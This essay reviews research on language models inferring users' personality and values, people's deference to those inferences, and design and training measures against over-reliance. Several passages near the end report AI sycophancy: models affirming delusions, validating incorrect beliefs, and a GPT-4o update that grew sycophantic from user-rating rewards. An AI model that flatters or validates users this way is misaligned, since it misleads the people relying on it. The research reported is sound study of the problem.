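The same problem affects most research on language models. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five from Facebook posts, and their scores correlated with self-reports at only 0.29 on average. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues gave seven newer models people's streams of thought or daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports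 about as well as friends' ratings usually do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family does, but later says that the researchers did not test this directly.

Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) went further in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* by using an outside check. Each day for two to three weeks, 108 people spent about a minute describing the most significant event of their day. Six models rated the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, and the average of their ratings correlated with people's own daily reports at 0.42, almost the same as published estimates of agreement between patients and people who know them (0.43 to 0.45). Trainee clinicians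 had also interviewed the participants, and the models' ratings of negative emotion correlated with the interviewers' at 0.54. For antagonism, which covers hostile and callous behaviour, neither the models' ratings nor people's own were clearly related to the interviewers'.

The models also described participants as less antagonistic than the participants described themselves. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up their worse behaviour when they talk about their day but will admit to it when asked. P6's chats had the same limitation, since a questionnaire had asked him about national security and Day had not.

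Other results are much weaker. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 mini estimate the Big Five scores of 518 people from interviews. The correlations with self-reports ranged from −0.09 to 0.16, so the estimates were close to useless. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants, the correlation for conscientiousness reached 0.72 among the rest, though the model still failed on openness. Even the 0.72 may overstate how well the model estimated individuals' traits. The participants included firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, and interviewers had asked each group different questions, so the model may have learned partly to recognise the group. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about their personality gets an estimate from a model without this training.

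The purpose of a conversation also seems to matter. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which chats designed to assess personality yielded correlations of about 0.44 to 0.45, while chats with an ordinary assistant gave the worst results.

In the most thorough test on attitudes and preferences, which are closer to values, a model predicted individuals' answers poorly. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.20. The typical prediction was about 75% "accurate", but this measure gives high scores to near misses. An answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 83%, and random answers scored 63%.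 A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and income, did as well as one given all the data. Much of what looks like insight into an individual may therefore be a good guess about people with similar demographics.

Park and colleagues got a more favourable result with models of 1,052 people built from two-hour interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the models matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70% for models that had only demographic facts. Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on this measure by knowing which answers most people give. This may also be why the values study found a correlation of 0.58 overall but almost no agreement on some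 individual values.

The newer personality and diary studies used language models from 2025. Current models may infer more from the same text, but they still have only the person's writing to work from.

### How far to move

If a model's estimate contains some information, ignoring it completely wastes that information. Statistics gives a benchmark for how much weight it deserves. Suppose that there is a correct rating, that the person's rating and the model's both miss it by random amounts, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. Let s be the typical size of the person's error and m the typical size of the model's. If the errors are independent, the combination that comes closest to the correct rating on average uses

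best weight on the model = s² / (s² + m²)

This is on the same scale as weight on advice. If s = 1 and m = 1.5 for the person who rated security 5 and read the model's rating of 2, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.31, and the best revised rating is 5 − 0.31 × 3, or about 4.1.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the model learns about people largely from what they say about themselves. Someone who wrongly believes that they are lazy will probably describe their weekends that way to a chatbot, which may then report that they seem lazy. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the formula becomes

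best weight on the model = (s² − r × s × m) / (s² + m² − 2 × r × s × m)

With r = 0.5, the weight is (1 − 0.75) / (3.25 − 1.5) = 0.14. The error sizes and correlations in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for self-assessments.

| Assumed s | Assumed m | Assumed correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Revised rating | Typical error after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
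| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 4.1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 4.7 | 0.95 |

In the second row, even the best revision reduces the typical error by only about 2%. The last row is closer to P6's situation, in which the model had almost no information.

The formula also shows when moving too far towards the model's answer is worse than not moving. With independent errors and the same values of s and m, any weight below about 0.62 improves on the first answer on average. The person who went from 5 to 3 gave the model a weight of 0.67, so ignoring it would have been slightly better. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the limit drops to 0.29. People usually move about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, which would be close to ideal with independent errors but slightly harmful with errors that correlate at 0.5.

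The assumption that neither side consistently rates too high or too low is doubtful for the model. If it scores undiscussed values about 1.5 points too low, its 2 should count as 3.5, and the best revised rating rises from 4.1 to about 4.5. The assumption looks safer for people, at least when they rate their personality. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found that people rated themselves no more favourably on average than others rated them. Both sets of ratings could still be too favourable.

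The person's own error is also hard to estimate. Asking someone the same question twice shows how much their answers vary, but a person who is consistently wrong about themselves would give the same wrong answer both times.

### Whether there is a correct answer

The benchmark makes sense only if there is a fact for a rating to match. Researchers who study the accuracy of personality judgments usually assume there is. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* states this assumption explicitly, and also assumes that researchers need several kinds of evidence to approximate the truth. The first assumption is easy to accept for talkativeness, since researchers can count the words in a recording. It is less obvious that there is a fact about whether P6 values national security at level 5 or level 4. He may never have considered the subject before the questionnaire, in which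 case he had no settled value for either rating to match.

The philosopher Richard Moran raises a different objection in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), a book about first-person authority, the special standing that people's sincere statements about their own attitudes usually have. One explanation for this authority is that people have better evidence about themselves than others do, which Nisbett and Wilson's experiments put in doubt. Moran's explanation is that people are in a position to make up their minds. Someone who asks themselves whether they believe it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not their own psychology. By reaching a conclusion about the weather, they also settle what they believe.

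Moran contrasts this with a patient whose analyst's interpretations convince her that she feels betrayed by someone. She accepts the evidence that she has this attitude, but when she considers whether the person really did betray her, she may conclude that they didn't. She then knows about her attitude much as she might know about a stranger's, and she can't state it as her own view.

P6 was in a similar position when he read the model's explanation. He asked whether the text described him, and agreed that he didn't think about national security. To make up his mind in Moran's sense, he would have had to ask whether a country's security and stability matter, and his chat history has no bearing on that question.

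P9, who accepted a low score for caring about nature, could either lower her own rating to fit her behaviour or keep it at 5 and start doing more. Her chart didn't show this choice, and a model that predicts people from their past conduct leaves out the second option.

Moran's argument applies best to attitudes that people hold for reasons, such as beliefs, intentions and many values. It applies less well to traits such as talkativeness, because people don't become less talkative just by concluding that silence is better. As Vazire writes, "Personality is not who you think you are; it's who you are." People can also fail to live by commitments they sincerely hold. A manager may honestly say that she values frankness and still punish everyone who disagrees with her. She has authority over what she is committed to, but her staff are better judges of whether she lives up to it.

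Accepting a description can also make it true. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that they care little about security might leave a salaried job to freelance, and a year later the claim may be accurate even if it was wrong at first.

Even if no rating was ever correct, a person can still ask whether they endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about. The freelancer may be glad to have become less cautious, even after learning that the chatbot was guessing. P6 might feel differently about his rating of 2 once he knew that it came mostly from his silence. This standard leaves the decision with the person whose values are being rated.

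A person's agreement with a model's explanation after reflection is limited evidence that the explanation is right, because they have already read it and it may have shaped their reflection. People in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended opinions that researchers had falsely attributed to them minutes before. Agreement is stronger evidence when it survives checks that the explanation couldn't have influenced.

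### Checking a revision

A sensible check is to look for evidence that doesn't come from the chat or from the model's description of it. Vazire's results suggest that a candid friend is a good source on how creative someone is, but a poor one on how anxious they feel. A few weeks of daily notes would be better for assessing anxiety. For a value, it helps to recall past decisions in which honouring it meant giving something up, such as taking a safer job over a better-paid one.

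A second chatbot that reads the same messages adds much less. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* points out that when two judges disagree about a trait, at least one of them must be wrong, so agreement is necessary for accuracy, though not sufficient. Wright and colleagues found that averaging several models' scores gave the best match with self-reports, presumably because averaging removes each model's quirks. But averaging can't fill in what the text leaves out, and no model would have found anything about national security in P6's chats.

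A person can also check a revised self-assessment by waiting. They write down their own answer before reading the model's, then answer again some weeks later without rereading the explanation. If the new view has faded, it probably rested on how persuasive the text seemed at the time. If it has lasted, that is weaker evidence in its favour, because false feedback can also have lasting effects, as in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues. A one-point difference in either direction means little, since ratings drift that much on their own.

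The quickest check is for the person to give a model the same messages in a new conversation and ask for the best case for a different score, without saying which score they prefer. If that case would have convinced them equally well, the first explanation gave them little reason to change their view, however many true details it contained. The first verdict may still be right, but the person is back to what they thought before, along with any forgotten facts that the two explanations brought to mind.

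P6 could have tried this with national security by asking a model to argue for a 5. The model might have written that he has always lived in stable countries and takes their safety for granted. That explanation fits his silence on the subject as well as "not really something I think about" does, and he might have recognised himself in it just as quickly.

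## How model behaviour and interface design change the effect

Few people will think to ask a chatbot to argue against its own judgment of them, so researchers have tried to build similar checks into the software. These checks can make users think before they see the answer, change what the answer contains, or change how the model itself responds. Researchers have tested many of them on people, but the tasks involved meals, logic problems and short essays rather than self-assessments.

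### Before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One version had people decide before seeing the advice and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third gave advice only on request.

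When the AI was wrong, people using these versions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people working without AI got those questions right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%).

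P6 had already done something like the first version. He rated national security himself before he saw the model's rating, and he still deferred to it. However, choosing a number takes a few seconds and requires no reasons. Bem's theory implies that writing down relevant experiences first might protect people better, but the forcing experiments didn't test this.

Newer studies of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

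Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. None of these exercises significantly reduced acceptance of faulty drafts compared with no exercise. People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but participants found the questions about changes more helpful. People's belief that an exercise helped them think is therefore weak evidence that it improved their thinking.

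The most direct test with a chatbot is Chen and Gero's *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026). They had 24 people write short paragraphs with GPT-4o under six kinds of friction. In one, users had to draft their own answer before the chatbot would comment on it and add ideas. This raised their sense of owning the text from 2.0 with an ordinary chatbot to about 3 on a five-point scale, and frustrated them less than any other friction. But it did not significantly improve their memory of what they had written.

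A version that replied only with questions had a larger effect. It raised the ownership rating by 2.25 points, and people who used it later recalled about 78% of their text, compared with 38% after using the ordinary chatbot and 88% after writing alone.

A stronger sense of ownership isn't necessarily good when the text is about oneself. Suppose someone writes "I think I avoid conflict" and the chatbot adds that this is because they fear rejection. They may feel that the whole account is theirs because they wrote the first half. A test on self-assessments would need to check whether people could still tell which half they had written.

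Designers can also tell people about a model's leanings in advance. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw a description of the AI's values before writing relied on it 20.1% less on average than people who didn't. For P6, the equivalent would be a note that the model tends to rate national security low. He could use it to decide which scores to discount, which he couldn't do with a general warning about bias. But people who rely less on an AI's text may still adopt its opinions, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings about biased writing assistants did not reduce the shift in users' attitudes.

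### In the answer itself

*AI and My Values*, the paper on the values study, proposes that explanations should include reasons against the verdict, show uncertainty and link to the messages they are based on. Cheng and colleagues suggest offering several interpretations instead of one. Neither team tested whether these changes affect how people see themselves. The table gives an invented example of each change, applied to P6's low score.

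| Proposal | What P6 might have read (invented) | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for and against | He never mentioned national security, but the chatbot never asked about it, and he may take it for granted. | Tested on people, with exam problems and other decisions |
| Stated uncertainty | The chats contain almost no evidence, so any score from 1 to 6 is possible. | Tested on people, with factual, logic and estimation questions |
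| Links to messages | Messages about national security: none. | Similar source links tested on people, with factual questions |
| Several interpretations | He may not care about it, may feel too safe to think about it, or may not discuss it with friends. | Proposed |

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues was too small to show that giving both sides helps. Ghosh and colleagues describe more encouraging research on contrastive explanations, which give the AI's reasons for choosing one option over a plausible alternative. These explanations have reduced over-reliance in decision tasks and sometimes helped people learn. In a self-assessment, the obvious alternative is the user's own answer, so the model would have to explain why it chose 2 instead of 5, and for P6 the only evidence it could have cited was his silence.

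Much of this research may not carry over to questions about oneself, because explanations protect people best when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, which used tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions and full ones reduced it further. People can check a suggested path by tracing it, but to check a claim about their values they have to do most of the work of answering the question themselves.

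*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to how a model's advice is presented, with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Depending on the group, the advice carried a disclaimer, highlighted its most uncertain words, or guided people without stating the answer. The changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell when to follow the model, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance.

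The highlighting marks words for which the model had plausible alternatives, not uncertainty about the person. A model could assign high probability to every word in "not really something I think about" without any evidence that P6 doesn't value national security. Letting the model return "No data" instead of a score, as Koo and colleagues did, would be more useful. They tested how that option affected the ratings, but not how it affected people's judgements of themselves.

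Links to the original messages help only if people open them, and most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also concludes that people still over-rely on a chatbot when they have fact-checking tools beside it. A link would have taken P1 to his remark about the kebab. For P6 there was no message to link to, so the interface would need to show him clearly that the list of messages was empty.

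### Changing how the model responds

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of making models less likely to give "oracular" replies, which supply an interpretation, decision or script for the user. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, a reply telling them to do it is oracular, but one that describes PhD programmes or encourages them to reflect is not. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the replies, and it agreed with two human annotators (kappa = 0.64 and 0.66) slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.72).

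The first method adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the user wants to work the matter out themselves, get a fast answer, or build lasting understanding. The researchers tried this on three commercial models and four smaller ones with downloadable weights. The models consistently gave fewer oracular replies when told that the user wanted to work the matter out, and they gave more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. The goal of lasting understanding had mixed results.

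In another version, the model itself chose which of the three goals the user had before replying. The commercial models chose a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, compared with 8% or less for the smaller models. A more general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals did not reduce oracular replies.

The second method retrains the model. The researchers took 6,821 prompts that had received an oracular reply and had Gemini write a less oracular alternative for each. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. It compares how likely the model is to produce each reply now with how likely it was before training:

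margin = log(new probability of preferred reply / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected reply / old probability)

Training increases this margin. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the margin rises from 0 to about 1.4. The researchers could retrain only the four smaller models, because they had no access to the weights of the commercial ones. On new prompts, retraining reduced oracular replies about as much as prompting did.

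Gemini wrote the preferred replies and was the main judge of the results, so the retrained models may partly have learned to produce replies that Gemini rates as less oracular. The researchers also checked the labels with other models. A larger limitation is that they measured only the replies, so it is unknown whether people who receive the new replies defer less. In their experiment on relationship and work decisions, people who made at least one oracle request changed their leaning by an average of 1.16 points during the conversation, compared with 0.89 for the others, but those who made such requests may have been less settled to begin with.

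A reply can also influence someone through its choice of facts, as Rathje and colleagues found, even if it states no conclusion about that person. For example, a chatbot that asks, "When did you last put your career first?" prompts people to look for a memory of doing so, without telling them that they are ambitious.

Developers can also make a model less agreeable. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a test by De la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech. In 1,280 conversations, eight models talked to a simulated user with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user reduced replies affirming the delusions by 73.8%. Adding a step in which the model checked its own reply raised the reduction to 77%.

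Studies with people suggest that chatbots that disagree with users make them less certain but may not make them more independent. Hedrih reports that in political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain. But in the three-week study that Cheng and colleagues analysed, people assigned to a chatbot that contradicted them made oracle requests in 5.5% of their messages, compared with 4.4% for a balanced one. The contradicting chatbot's own replies were also more oracular. This makes sense, because a chatbot can give a verdict by contradicting someone ("You're being unfair to her") as well as by agreeing with them.

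A model's tone can matter as well as its instructions. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that warmer models were more likely to validate users' incorrect beliefs, particularly when users disclosed vulnerability. The researchers want developers to test small changes to a model's character before release.

### Developers' written rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should help people reason well by their own standards, and that relying on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant should help users make their own best decisions and should not be sycophantic. These rules still allow a model to interpret someone's feelings or values when asked.

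The evidence on whether models follow their developers' rules is indirect. In its own analysis, Anthropic judged Claude sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same prompts to several model families, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most oracular replies. Neither result shows that a model broke its developer's rules, since the user might endorse a direct answer on reflection. But the commercial models tend to respond as though people want a fast answer, which is hard to reconcile with helping them reason for themselves. Newer models may behave differently.

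### What these measures cost

People often prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Braden Hall and William Hart tested this in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 and summarised by Lee. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

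The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and longer replies aren't always a sign of open-mindedness. Tomaino's experiments suggest that people who argue with a chatbot may mostly be thinking of reasons to keep their original view.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people preferred sycophantic models for personal advice. User ratings can turn this preference into a training signal. Lee writes that OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. One cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

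People's preference for less oracular replies depends on what they are asked to look for. Cheng and colleagues had 198 people compare original replies with those from the retrained models. People chose the retrained model's reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation, though 53% was not reliably more than half. An automated quality measure also gave the lowest scores to the models that had become least oracular, partly because they asked more clarifying questions, which the measure scored as less helpful.

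Friction has a similar problem. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports one researcher's view that professionals may tolerate friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers typically abandon systems that impose it.

Users who stay may find a way around the friction. When Chen and Gero required prompts of at least 20 words, one participant padded them with repeated letters and another pasted in text the model had already written. Someone who doesn't want to describe their own feelings first could also enter filler or pasted text.

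Forcing may also be least effective for the people who need it most. In the 2021 experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from it, and the three measures in the psychiatric study failed particularly among people who don't. Some designs would exclude people for other reasons. One of Chen and Gero's required users to hold down four keys at once to read a reply, which someone with limited use of their hands could not do. Requiring users to write about themselves first would be harder on people who struggle with writing or are using a second language.

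A chatbot that does not interpret its users would also fail to tell them things they want to know. P17 realised from the model's reasoning that he had misunderstood some questions, and one of Koo's participants remembered conversations he had not taken into account. Neither would have learned as much from a chatbot that only asked questions. Chen and Gero's participants complained about the version that did this. One already knew what they wanted to argue and needed "information or things to back up my thoughts", but the chatbot kept asking questions.

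Many people seem to want both direction and help reaching their own conclusion. Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories how an AI should answer personal questions. Of these, 24 wanted an equal balance of the two, 22 leaned towards help, and six leaned towards being told what to do. A chatbot could try to provide that balance by asking for the user's view and reasons, then giving its reading with the evidence on both sides. With P6, it would first have asked whether his country's security mattered to him, and his answer would have been the model's first evidence on the subject.
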